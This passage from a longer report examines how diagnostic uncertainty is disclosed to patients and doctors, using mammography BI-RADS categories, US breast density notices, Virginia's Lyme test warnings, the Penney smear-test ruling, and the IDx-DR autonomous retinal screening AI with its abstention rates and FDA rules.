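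Its early drafts opened with a general explanation of diagnostic uncertainty. Some patients in the focus groups thought this sounded like an evasive legal caveat, and the team cut most of it. Users could easily react the same way to a standard warning under every chatbot answer. The focus groups especially liked wording that described doctor and patient working together and explicitly invited the patient to help reach the diagnosis.

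### Worry, overload, time and needless tests

The evidence supports the objection that disclosure worries people, but the average effect was modest and most participants thought disclosure was worth the worry. *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry* compares this with palliative care, where doctors once feared that frank talk about dying would do harm, but research found that patients preferred honesty. The comparison is limited because dying patients are worrying about something real. If a doctor warned all 500 patients in the hypothetical chest-pain tool's 2% group, 490 of them would worry about a heart attack they were not having. Alerting the other ten may justify that worry, but only if the warning changes what those ten do.

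The video study is somewhat reassuring about overload, since three-quarters of the ratings for understanding were 9 or 10 out of 10. However, the participants were unusually well educated, and they rated their own understanding, which is weaker evidence than a test. Lack of time is harder to solve. In the 2021 review, family doctors agreed that they should explain uncertainty but said that short appointments limited how much they could do. The Cambridge researchers deliberately left their uncertain scripts longer because explaining doubt takes longer in practice. Twenty-one items may suit a discharge from hospital, but they would take up the whole of a family doctor's appointment.

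Whether patients lose confidence in a doctor who admits doubt seems to depend on the wording, but the studies disagree too much to support a further conclusion. There is even less evidence on whether admitting doubt leads to needless tests. Participants wanted further investigations slightly more after the uncertain video, by 0.31 points (99% interval −0.70 to 1.31), which neither confirms nor refutes Justice Prosser's fear of defensive medicine. The study also could not measure what a doctor does when a frightened patient asks for a scan.

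*A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* counts eleven publications that advise clinicians to acknowledge uncertainty openly, supported by data from only three studies. The advice may still be right, because patients are entitled to the truth whether or not a trial shows that it improves their health. But the case for disclosure as a safety measure depends on whether patients come back sooner when a disease gets worse, whether doctors then find it in time, and how many healthy people return unnecessarily. None of the experiments described here measured any of these outcomes.

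A trial could test whether explaining the reason for return advice brings patients back in time. It could randomise emergency departments to give the advice with or without the reason, then follow patients through hospital records. The trial would have to be large. If 2% of the patients sent home with chest pain were having a heart attack, a trial of 1,000 patients would include about 20 of them, or ten in each group, which is far too few to show whether the explanation made a difference.

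## Mammography: fixed risk categories for doctors and required notices for patients

Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) have far less choice over how to express doubt than the 36 hospital doctors in the Cambridge study. In the United States, they must assign each result to a standard category, and most categories correspond to a range of cancer probabilities. These categories mainly inform doctors. Federal rules also require the clinic to send every patient a fixed paragraph about how breast density affects a mammogram.

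### A percentage behind each word

The American College of Radiology first published its Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) in 1993. The current edition, v2025, came out in November 2025. According to *BI-RADS v2025* (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, 2026), the new edition kept the category structure and the probability thresholds. The College's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) lists them as follows.

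| Category | Likelihood of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Negative | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 2: Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3: Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Repeat imaging in six months |
| 4A: Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B: Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C: High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
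| 5: Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

Category 0 is for incomplete examinations, and category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already proved.

Suppose a radiologist calls Anna back for more images after a routine mammogram, sees a smooth oval lump and chooses category 3, "probably benign". Her family doctor then knows that the chance of cancer is at most 2% and that she needs another scan in six months. This makes "probably" more specific than it was in the study of trauma notes, which counted the word as certain.

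Under Washington's rule in *Davies*, a doctor might have considered a heart attack ruled out at Anna's 2% risk. Radiologists do not rule out breast cancer at a 2% risk. They can wait six months because a cancer in this category is unlikely to spread in that time, whereas a possible heart attack can't wait that long.

Since 2013, BI-RADS has also let radiologists record the probability of cancer separately from their recommendation. AuntMinnie's *New BI-RADS uncouples assessment and management* quotes a radiologist who explains that doctors who wanted a biopsy of a probably benign lump once had to consider moving it up to category 4. Now they can leave it in category 3 and still recommend the biopsy, for example because of the patient's circumstances. The category remains an estimate of risk, so a clinic can still compare it with patients' outcomes.

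The percentages often don't reach the patient. The federal rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires the report to use words such as "Suspicious" but doesn't require percentages. A radiologist may add the subdivision 4A, 4B or 4C but may not use it in place of "Suspicious", according to the American College of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ*. Elezaby, Li and colleagues (2018), in *ACR BI-RADS Assessment Category 4 Subdivisions in Diagnostic Mammography*, found a subdivision in only a third of 125,447 category 4 results. Without a subdivision, "Suspicious" could mean a 3% or a 90% chance of cancer.

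### Checking the categories against outcomes

Because each category has a stated range of cancer risk, a clinic can check it by following patients and counting the cancers. In national data, Elezaby, Li and colleagues found cancer in 7.6% of biopsied 4A cases, 22% of 4B and 69.3% of 4C, all within the stated ranges. For category 3, RSNA's *Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020) describes a study by Wendie Berg and colleagues of 43,628 women whom radiologists had recalled after screening. Within two years, 810 of them (1.86%) were diagnosed with cancer. Most of those diagnoses came at or just after the six-month visit, which supports scheduling follow-up at six months.

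However, that 1.86% is close to the 2% limit, and it covers only women whose outcomes the researchers knew. They excluded 108,811 others for insufficient follow-up. About 64,000 of these had been scanned too recently, which leaves roughly 44,000, slightly more than the number in the analysis. If 2.2% of those 44,000 had cancer, the combined rate would exceed the limit.

A category's average risk can also be wrong for some groups. Berg's study excluded women who had already had breast cancer, and her preliminary figures suggested that as many as 15% of such women in category 3 had a malignancy. Telling a woman with that history that her risk was "at most 2%" would have badly misinformed her, even though that estimate was accurate for the women in the main study.

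Individual radiologists also use the categories differently. Emily Ambinder and colleagues compared 13 breast radiologists at Johns Hopkins and found that they put between 8% and more than 19% of diagnostic mammograms in category 3 (reported by Walter in *‘Significant variability’ found in radiologists’ BI-RADS category 3 usage rates*). Those who used category 3 more did not find more cancers, and they used categories 1 and 2 less. The researchers suggested that some of these radiologists' category 3 patients could have had a normal result instead of waiting six months.

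A clinic that checks only the 2% limit will miss these misclassifications, because patients with harmless findings lower the cancer rate. Suppose a radiologist puts 200 women in category 3. Of these, 180 have harmless findings that belong in category 2, and 20 have findings that call for a biopsy because they carry a 10% chance of cancer. On average, two of the 200 women will have cancer, a rate of 1%, which is within the limit even though all 200 are in the wrong category.

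National figures are consistent with such mixing. Elezaby, Mao and colleagues found in *Utilization and Cancer Yield of Probably Benign Assessment Category* (2022) that radiologists put 15.5% of diagnostic mammograms in category 3, and that 0.91% of the women in that category who could be followed had cancer. Calcium deposits and age over 70 were each associated with about four times the odds of cancer. In Jeff Hall's *Stamatia Destounis, MD, FACR, Discusses Key Changes for the Updated BI-RADS System* (2026), Destounis, who chairs the college's breast imaging commission, says many radiologists would be surprised to find category 3 "running 20 percent or 30 percent". She thinks it should be a very small part of their work.

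Risk categories can also understate the risk of cancer. *Rethinking Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) 4*, a small study, found cancer in 25 of 136 patients in category 4A, or 18.4%, when the category allows at most 10%. The paper therefore recommends a careful look at the criteria. These patients would have needed a biopsy anyway, so the main harm was false reassurance beforehand. Understating the risk at the 2% boundary is more dangerous because it delays a biopsy by six months.

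Clinics have to audit some of this by law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates mammography clinics, lists three figures in FDA's *Important Information* that each clinic must calculate every year, both for each radiologist and for the clinic as a whole:

- the recall rate, which is how often radiologists call patients back after screening;
- the cancer detection rate;
- the positive predictive value, which counts cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, as i-o-trak's *What data are facilities responsible for collecting and reviewing* explains.

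None of these is the cancer rate in category 3. The American College of Radiology added category 3 outcomes to its own basic audit only in the latest edition, according to its *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025).

Audit targets also need careful reading. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports a study in which only 31.7% of radiologists reached an acceptable level on all seven measures. But one measure required a radiologist to be in the middle half of the group, so about half had to fail it however good they were. A stated cancer probability is a better standard because every radiologist could meet it.

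### The density notice

Dense breast tissue and tumours both look white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide a tumour. Dense tissue also makes cancer somewhat more likely. If Anna's result is normal, her clinic therefore has to tell her how dense her breasts are.

The FDA issued the rule in March 2023 and began enforcing it on 10 September 2024. Every patient must receive a plain-language summary within 30 days of the mammogram. If the result is "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy", the summary must arrive within seven days of the final reading. The duty falls on the clinic, which corresponds to the deployer of an AI tool, rather than on Anna's family doctor or the machine's manufacturer. Inspectors check the clinic's compliance each year.

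The summary must include one of two fixed paragraphs. Each tells the patient whether her breast tissue is dense, explains that dense tissue "makes it harder to find breast cancer on a mammogram" and raises the risk of the disease, and advises her to talk to her healthcare provider. The paragraph for patients with dense tissue adds that further imaging tests may help find cancers in some people with dense tissue.

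In its explanation of the rule, the FDA (2023) gives "Your mammogram shows no sign of cancer" as acceptable wording for a normal result. On its own, that sentence could lead Anna to think she has no cancer, but from the density paragraph she also learns how the test can miss a cancer and whether this applies to her. The discharge checklist's model answer about a normal X-ray had no such qualification.

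The patient's notice does not state how much harder it is to find a cancer in dense breast tissue. The clinical report to her doctor gives slightly more detail. It sorts density into four grades and includes a warning that the highest "lowers the sensitivity of mammography". Neither document has to give the share of cancers that mammograms miss at each grade.

Before the federal rule, what women were told about their breast density depended on where they lived. Connecticut passed the first state notice law in 2009. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports the FDA's count that 38 states had passed similar laws or acted in some other way by the time of its rule. DenseBreast-info, an education website, puts the number at 39 plus Washington, D.C. Some states required a letter only to women with dense breasts, while others required general information that did not tell a woman whether her own breasts were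 dense. Patel, Ridgeway and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral and psychological impact of returning breast density results to Latinas*, note that the notices also varied in readability, which could confuse or worry women who find health information hard to follow. State requirements can still apply if they do not conflict with the federal paragraph.

### Worry, confusion and what women did next

Most women do not seem to find it very upsetting to learn their breast density. In *Confusion and Anxiety Following Breast Density Notification*, about a fifth of the women who had received a notice said that knowing their density made them feel anxious, confused or both. *The Impact of Breast Density Notification on Anxiety in South Australian Women* used a validated questionnaire and found no link between a notice of high density and increased anxiety. It had only 100 participants, 34 of them with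 dense breasts, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also found that a significant proportion of the women already had severe anxiety, and recommended taking them into account when wording a notice.

The anxious women in the first study mostly mentioned a family history of breast cancer or the fact that mammograms work less well in dense breasts. The notice is meant to convey that second fact, so some of the worry shows that women had understood it. Confusion is a better reason to change the wording, because the confused women wanted to know more about how density affects cancer risk and what they should do about it, and the federal paragraph leaves both questions to their doctor.

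Women's responses to breast density notification varied with language and education. *Breast cancer worry, uncertainty, and perceived risk following breast density notification* reports on a mostly Hispanic group of women followed after screening. Women who knew about breast density temporarily thought their cancer risk was higher, but they did not worry more. Those whose main language was Spanish also became temporarily less certain about their risk and screening options. Among women with less education, those eligible for a dense-breast notice gave higher estimates of their own risk.

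*The impact of breast density notification on psychosocial outcomes*, a systematic review, similarly reports that Spanish-speaking women who knew about breast density were more uncertain about their cancer risk. Among women whose main language was English, there was no clear difference, with odds ratios of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.75) and 0.99 (0.54 to 1.81), where 1 means no difference. The intervals are wide enough to allow for a real effect in either direction.

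The review also describes a 2013 study in which White women defined breast density more accurately than Black women, with average scores of 2.77 and 2.27. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for education. A clinic could send every patient the same notice and still inform some much better than others. Translation alone would not close this gap, because education mattered among women who had no language barrier. Patel and colleagues designed a randomised trial to test whether adding an educational component to the notice would increase Latina women's knowledge and reduce their anxiety.

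It is harder to tell whether notices help women avoid harm. Women in *Confusion and Anxiety Following Breast Density Notification* overwhelmingly intended to return for their next mammogram, so the notice does not seem to have discouraged them. The paper also cites an experiment by Yeh and colleagues with a hypothetical notice, in which anxiety predicted women's plans for mammograms and ultrasound more consistently than age or minority status did. Both findings concern intentions, and a woman who intends to have an ultrasound may find that her insurance does not cover it. PcMED Project's *FDA Finalizes New Mammography Dense Breast Notification Rule* reports that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists tells its members to obey notice laws but sees a lack of evidence that additional screening improves outcomes. If so, a woman who follows the advice to talk to her doctor may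 find that the doctor is uncertain too.

### Virginia's Lyme warning

In 2013 Virginia required anyone who ordered a laboratory test for Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, to give the patient a much blunter written notice, reproduced in the Virginia Code's *Lyme disease testing information disclosure* (2014). The notice warned that standard tests often give false negatives and false positives, and that a negative result does not necessarily mean the patient is free of the disease. It advised patients whose symptoms continued to ask about "retesting or additional treatment".

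The bill's supporters wanted to protect patients from missed infections. In *Lyme Disease Legislation Passes the General Assembly* (Hugo, 2013), a state delegate who backed the bill repeated a campaign group's claim that 71% of patients who take the test get a false negative. Taken literally, this would mean that at least 71% of the people tested have Lyme disease, since only someone with the disease can get a false negative. The group may have meant that 71% of infected patients test negative.

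The scientific objection is that the warning is right for some patients and misleading for others. The standard blood test looks for antibodies, which take weeks to build up, so it misses many recent infections but very few that have lasted for months. Suppose Anna has the test a week after a tick bite, and her neighbour has it after six months of a swollen knee. A negative result is weak evidence in Anna's case, and she may need another test later, but it is strong evidence that her neighbour does not have Lyme disease. The notice mentioned that testing too early can produce a false negative, but it gave both of them the same advice. The neighbour might ask for antibiotics he does not need while the real cause of his knee problem goes untreated.

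The 2013 law expired on 1 July 2018. In March 2019, Virginia approved a replacement, the Virginia General Assembly's *Lyme disease; disclosure of information to patients* (2019), which was still in force in March 2026. The Code of Virginia's *Lyme disease test result information* (2019) requires the laboratory to attach a notice to the results it sends to the healthcare provider. The notice warns that tests vary and can be inaccurate, so a patient "may not be able to rely on a positive or negative result". It encourages providers to discuss the result with the patient but does not require them to.

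The new version is shorter and less useful. It omits the explanation about antibodies, which would have helped Anna judge her own result, and the safety-netting advice to return if symptoms continue. It also covers positive results but includes nothing about when they are likely to be wrong. A laboratory that complies is immune from civil liability unless it is grossly negligent or commits wilful misconduct, so it benefits from sending the notice even if no patient reads it.

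### General notices and statements about the patient

The density notice is more informative than Virginia's boilerplate Lyme notice, mainly because it depends on the patient's own images. A mammography clinic can't choose between the two density paragraphs until a radiologist has looked at those images, whereas a Virginia laboratory could print its warning before the blood sample arrived. A general warning can still help someone who thinks tests are never wrong, but it can't help them decide whether to doubt a particular result.

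An inspector can easily check that a clinic has included fixed wording, and the wording does not depend on a busy doctor's ability to explain doubt. However, this check does not show whether patients understood it. Patients may also come to ignore a paragraph they receive every year, and those in the Boston focus groups disliked an opening that sounded like a legal caveat.

A more personal statement could be wrong about the patient. One radiologist might put a mammogram in category 2 and another might put it in category 3, and statistical models disagreed similarly in the ovarian cancer experiment. A clinic can reduce this problem by describing the group's risk instead of claiming to know the individual's. In its letter about Anna's breast lump, the clinic could explain that fewer than 20 in every 1,000 women with findings like hers turned out to have cancer, and that the scan in six months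 is meant to find those cancers. The clinic could support that statement with its audit, provided it also checked how often its radiologists used the category and whether the figure held for women with Anna's history.

For diagnostic software, the warning "This tool can make mistakes" is as general as Virginia's, and a notice that a clinic uses AI gives a patient even less information about her result. For Anna's chest pain, the hypothetical tool could instead report that 10 of the 500 patients with the same score were having a heart attack, and that a blood test could help show whether she is having one.

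## Smear tests and retinal scans: passing on the cases a reader is unsure of

A notice about breast density helps only a patient who understands and acts on it. Another way to deal with doubt is for the person reading a test to pass an unclear case to someone with more skill or better equipment. In 1999 an English health authority lost a case because the screeners who read its cervical smear tests had not done this.

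Sandra Penney, Helen Palmer and Lesley Cannon had smears between 1989 and 1992. Screeners at a Kent hospital reported all four of their slides, two of which were Palmer's, as negative. Each woman later developed cervical cancer and had a hysterectomy.

The England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999) describes how the screening worked. A screener examined six to eight slides an hour and could clear a normal one without anyone else looking at it. If the screener saw or suspected something abnormal, the slide went to a checker, who passed it to a pathologist unless satisfied that it was normal. If doubt still remained, the result was "borderline" and the woman had another smear within a year. If a slide had too few readable cells, it was "inadequate" and she had another smear within three months.

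### Three questions about a slide

The court held that the trial judge had to answer three questions:

- What was there to see on the slide?
- Could a screener taking reasonable care have failed to see it?
- Could a competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

As in other misdiagnosis claims, the judge decides what was visible, even if eminent experts disagree, and the Bolam test generally governs whether a competent screener could have missed or dismissed it.

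In Penney's case, the experts met before the trial and agreed that her slide showed four or five groups of inflamed cells with visible changes, and that it "was not a normal slide". None of them argued that a careful screener could have missed these cells. They disagreed about whether a screener who saw them could still call the slide negative. Two experts for the health authority thought so, and under the Bolam test that would usually have been enough for the authority to win.

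The experts' defence of the screener failed because it contradicted their own account of the screener's job. The judge asked one of them, Dr Hudson, whether screeners should pass on a slide unless they had "absolute confidence" that it was normal. She said yes, and the other experts took the same approach. Nobody could explain how a screener in 1993 might have told harmless inflammation from early cancer in cells like Penney's, so under the experts' own rule the slide should have been passed on. The judge rejected their defence as one of the rare professional opinions that do not withstand logical analysis, and the appeal court agreed.

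The duty to pass on doubtful slides therefore came from the profession, not from what patients would want. Liddell and colleagues point out that the screeners were trained to notice abnormalities, not to interpret them. A screener could meet the duty without knowing whether Penney had cancer.

The experts disagreed most about Palmer's second slide. One thought urgent referral was "absolutely mandatory", while two others would have called the slide negative. The court thought this disagreement itself showed that no screener could treat the slide as harmless. A software developer could apply the same idea by running several models on each patient and referring the patients for whom the models give different results, as the ovarian cancer models often did.

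Dyer (1999) reports in *Health authority loses cervical smear appeal* that the Department of Health had supported the appeal because it feared the original ruling would require unattainable accuracy and threaten the national programme. The health authority argued that passing on every doubt would overload the system and distress women needlessly. The judges replied that a missed cancer can kill, whereas a needless referral leads at worst to some anxiety and a repeat smear.

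That is a good answer for any one woman, but it doesn't deal with the number of slides. A background report agreed by both sides noted that screening the whole population would be impossible if checkers or pathologists had to report every smear. The court avoided the problem by limiting its ruling to four slides with obvious abnormalities. It also stressed that a missed cancer does not prove negligence, and national standards at the time accepted that screeners would miss 5% to 15% of abnormal smears. The Irish Supreme Court has since considered the "absolute confidence" test too. According to Ireland's State Claims Agency, quoted in the Medical Independent, the court reaffirmed the ordinary Irish principles of professional negligence as the only test.

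*Penney* also limits the defence that succeeded in the Scottish case about the brain cyst. A known miss rate is a much weaker defence for a reader who noticed something odd, could not explain it and reported a normal result.

### A scan that can end without a result

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't found early. Fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

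In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that could give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the images. The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, sells it as LumineticsCore. A member of staff at Anna's family doctor's surgery would take two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough, and another looks for signs of disease. The surgery then receives one of three outputs:

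| Output | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Referral to an eye specialist |
| More than mild retinopathy not detected | Another test in 12 months |
| Insufficient image quality | New photographs or referral |

The last output is an abstention, similar to an "inadequate" smear result. IDx-DR has no equivalent of "borderline". If Anna's photographs are sharp but the signs of disease are ambiguous, the software still reports "detected" or "not detected", in the same words as for a clear case.

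A developer can still pass on some of this doubt by setting the threshold for "detected" low enough that most patients with ambiguous scans go to a specialist, though this also produces more false alarms.

### The trial, with and without the refusals

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR on people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. If the software rejected the photographs three times, the operator gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and could try three more times. A certified photographer then took wider and more detailed images, and three expert readers graded them without seeing the software's output. The developer paid for the trial and Abràmoff was one of the developer's directors, but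 an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the developer until the end.

Of 900 people enrolled, 892 completed the procedures, and the experts could fully grade 852 of them. The software gave a result for 819 of those 852 (96.1%) and no result for the other 33. Among the 819, it detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model, which also corrected the specificity for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients.

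Neither accuracy figure includes the 33 refusals. Ten of those people had more than mild retinopathy and 23 did not, so both figures can be recalculated with them included.

| How the 33 refusals count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| As wrong answers | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
| As referrals to a specialist | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |

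Counting refusals as wrong answers lowers sensitivity below the trial's goal of 85%, but not below the 75% that its statistical test had to rule out. If every refused patient sees a specialist, however, sensitivity is slightly higher than the published figure, because the specialists find the ten with disease. The software's output is the same in both cases, so the result depends on whether the surgery refers the patient and whether the patient goes.

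The software also gave a result to most of the people whose disease it failed to detect. Ten people with more than mild retinopathy received no result, while 25 received "not detected", about one in 23 of everyone given that result. The proportion would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic with fewer high-risk patients, and the software did detect every case of the most advanced form of the disease. Still, someone who saw IDx-DR reject blurred photographs might reasonably assume that its other results were certain. Positive results were less reliable than negative ones, since 65 of the 238 people with "detected" did not have more than mild retinopathy.

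A developer can even make a tool look more accurate by having it refuse to give a result for more patients. With its threshold at 10%, the hypothetical chest-pain tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 54%. If it refused to give a result for the 400 patients in the 10% group, its sensitivity among the remaining 600 would be 83% and its specificity 91%, and it would look much better. But 400 patients would have no result, including 40 who were having a heart attack. Accuracy figures for a tool that abstains therefore mean little without its refusal rate.

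### Refusals in ordinary clinics

The trial kept refusals to 4% by repeating photographs for more than a third of participants and giving the drops to almost a quarter. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system in a German diabetes hospital without repeat photographs or drops, to imitate a busy clinic. Of 875 patients, 63.4% received a result. The software rejected the photographs of 26.1%, and staff could not obtain a full set for the other 10.5%.

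The version used in Germany sorts patients into no, mild, moderate or severe retinopathy. Its grade matched an eye doctor's examination in 54.2% of the patients it graded, but in only 34.2% of all the patients the doctors examined. Most mismatches were overestimates, and the software underestimated severity in only 4.8% of graded patients. Some of the disagreement may come from the doctors, because only one examined each patient and nobody checked the doctors' grades.

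The patients most in need of a result were less likely to get one. Those whose photographs the software rejected were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those who got a result. The software rejected the photographs of about 60% of patients whose cataracts obscured the view of the retina. Staff also failed to get a full set of photographs from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, more than three times the overall rate.

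The deployer can control some of this. A medical student who took photographs for the study had 46.9% of patients rejected on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months, the rate rose to 18.8%. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports a much better result from another primary care programme, where 93.6% of screenings succeeded and under 2% of patients needed drops.

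Other studies of IDx-DR show how much its measured accuracy depends on which patients are included and how disease is defined. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* left out 84 patients whose images IDx-DR had rated inadequate. Of the 758 patients in the final analysis, the system flagged 332, including 141 of the 142 who needed referral. In a Dutch study described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, the system's sensitivity was 91% under one set of grading criteria and 68% under another.

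A tool with a low refusal rate may be accepting images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a different system, used in India, that accepted 99.5% of eyes. Human graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes impossible to grade, including 21 with cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 50, and none of the 21 with cataracts. By contrast, a third system, in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, refused 20.9% of patients, while human graders would have refused 13.1%.

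### What the developer has to tell users

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category of device with its own requirements, called special controls. The eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* lists these controls, which also apply to later retinal software of the same type. The developer must test the device under realistic conditions and provide a training programme for taking good photographs. The labelling must explain what can spoil an image, describe the patients in the trial and report the device's performance "for each output, with confidence intervals". It must also warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care.

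Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, includes the product's warnings. The most useful one covers cases where the software cannot produce a result even after dilating drops. The patient "may have vision threatening diabetic retinopathy" or another problem such as a cataract, and should see an eye specialist. This prevents a clinic from treating "no result" as "nothing wrong". The warnings also list conditions the software does not look for, including glaucoma.

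These are much more specific than Virginia's Lyme notice, but most of the information reaches the clinic and not the patient. The summary says patients should be told that the software analyses their images to decide whether they need further examination, and that it does not treat retinopathy. The special controls do not require anyone to tell Anna that, in the trial, about one in 23 people with her "not detected" result had the disease. A mammography clinic has to explain to her why a normal result could be wrong, but a clinic that uses IDx-DR can just tell her to come back in a year.

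### Who pays for a wrong result

In a statement from the developer, Digital Diagnostics, Abràmoff describes the company as "uniquely accepting full accountability including legal liability for its AI performance". In a brochure, the company also states that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this contractual arrangement innovative but exceptional.

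The promise makes sense for a tool whose results no clinician checks. Anna's family doctor may not be able to read a retinal photograph and would be poorly placed to take responsibility for the software's mistake. The promise also gives the company, which knows the miss rate, a financial reason to reduce it.

The promise's benefit to Anna is less clear. A contract between the company and her clinic decides which of them pays, but it does not necessarily give her a claim against the company or spare her from proving fault. If the software missed her retinopathy, the company could argue, as in *Penney*, that some misses are unavoidable and that its labelling had disclosed how many to expect. A promise about the algorithm's performance also may not cover a clinic that receives an "insufficient quality" result and fails to refer her. Each refusal to grade an image could therefore shift risk from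 the developer to the clinic. A company that is liable only for wrong answers has a reason to give fewer answers, though nothing suggests that Digital Diagnostics set its quality threshold with this in mind.

### The case for abstention, and its costs

The best thing about abstention is that the patient has little to understand. Anna only needs to know that the test did not work and that she should see a specialist. She does not have to interpret a percentage or work out what "probably" means, and her doctor does not have to decide how much doubt she would want to hear about. This avoids the problem with the density notices, which were more useful to some women than to others because of differences in language and education.

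Abstention also compares well with the alternative, since many patients with diabetes have no eye examination at all. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a randomised trial in which every young person offered an autonomous AI examination during a diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those given a conventional referral and education. At Johns Hopkins, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 patients at clinics that referred people after either a positive result or no result. They found AI screening was associated with more at-risk patients reaching eye care.

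But a referral is a greater burden on patients here than it was in *Penney*. When a screener in Kent had doubts, the slide went to a colleague and the woman could stay at home unless she needed another smear. When IDx-DR gives no result, Anna has to find an eye specialist, take time off work and perhaps pay for the visit. Even among the young people in the randomised trial whose results were abnormal, only 64% saw an eye-care provider. People who hear only that their photographs were blurred may be less likely to go. This burden falls mostly on older patients and those with eye disease, because they are the ones who most often get no result.

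The refusal should therefore come with an appointment, ideally one that the clinic books before Anna leaves. It should also come with the reason for the appointment, because a patient who knows she may have a disease that threatens her sight has more reason to go. Giving the reason brings back some of the explaining that abstention seemed to avoid, though one sentence would be enough.

Abstention alone also doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that 25 people received a wrong "not detected". A tool could withhold that result in more of these cases by adding a "borderline" output for sharp but ambiguous images, though this would mean more referrals. Some errors would remain, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong result, so patients told "not detected" would still need to hear that the test can miss disease.

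Retinopathy usually develops slowly enough for Anna to wait for a specialist or be tested again next year. With chest pain she can't wait, so a tool that gives no estimate of her risk has to send her to someone who can examine her immediately. In a hospital, that person may be in the next room, but if she is using an app at home at night, "unable to give a result" is safe only if the app also tells her to seek emergency care.

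## What existing rules make clinical software disclose

The special controls for IDx-DR apply only to retinal software of the same type. Other clinical software comes under more general rules, which differ in who must disclose what to whom. Some cover a tool's average performance, at least one covers doubt about an individual patient, and several cover only the use of AI.

Suppose Anna is in hospital with a chest infection, and a program built into the hospital's electronic records alerts the doctor on duty that she has a high risk of sepsis. In the developer's tests, one alert in five was correct and the program missed three in ten cases of sepsis. Those figures describe its average performance, but there is also a reason for doubt specific to Anna. Nobody has measured her lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis, so the program has used a typical value instead.

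### Disclosure in exchange for exemption

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on the exemption. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

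- it does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor;
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or clinical guidelines;
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, on which patients, and for which groups its performance is untested or highly variable. These disclosures describe the tool in general, but the FDA also recommends that the output show "knowns/unknowns" about the individual patient, such as missing or corrupted data. In one example, a program uses the daily step counts of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up.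 It also shows the doctor how many days of data are missing and whether the counts vary a lot.

Giving headline figures about training data does not exempt software from FDA regulation as a device. In one FDA example, a program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its labelling mentions 100,000 training cases from ten sites. The agency would still regulate it because a doctor could not see which parts of the patient's record it used, how varied the training patients were or what drove the recommendation.

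Of the American rules described here, this guidance comes closest to requiring disclosure of doubt about one patient. It still falls well short of a duty, because developers may meet the condition in other ways and don't need the FDA's clearance to sell exempt software. The guidance also doesn't recommend disclosing a probability or a range around it, so a doctor could learn that a test result was missing without learning how much it might have changed the estimate.

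The guidance lets software give a doctor a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable", a phrase it does not define. A program that gives one specific diagnosis would normally fail the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. If Anna's family doctor enters months of bowel trouble, the program could name only irritable bowel syndrome because it puts the chance of cancer at 1%. Under *Davies*, a Washington doctor decides when a disease is unlikely enough to dismiss, but here the developer would have made that decision, and the doctor might never see the 1% estimate.

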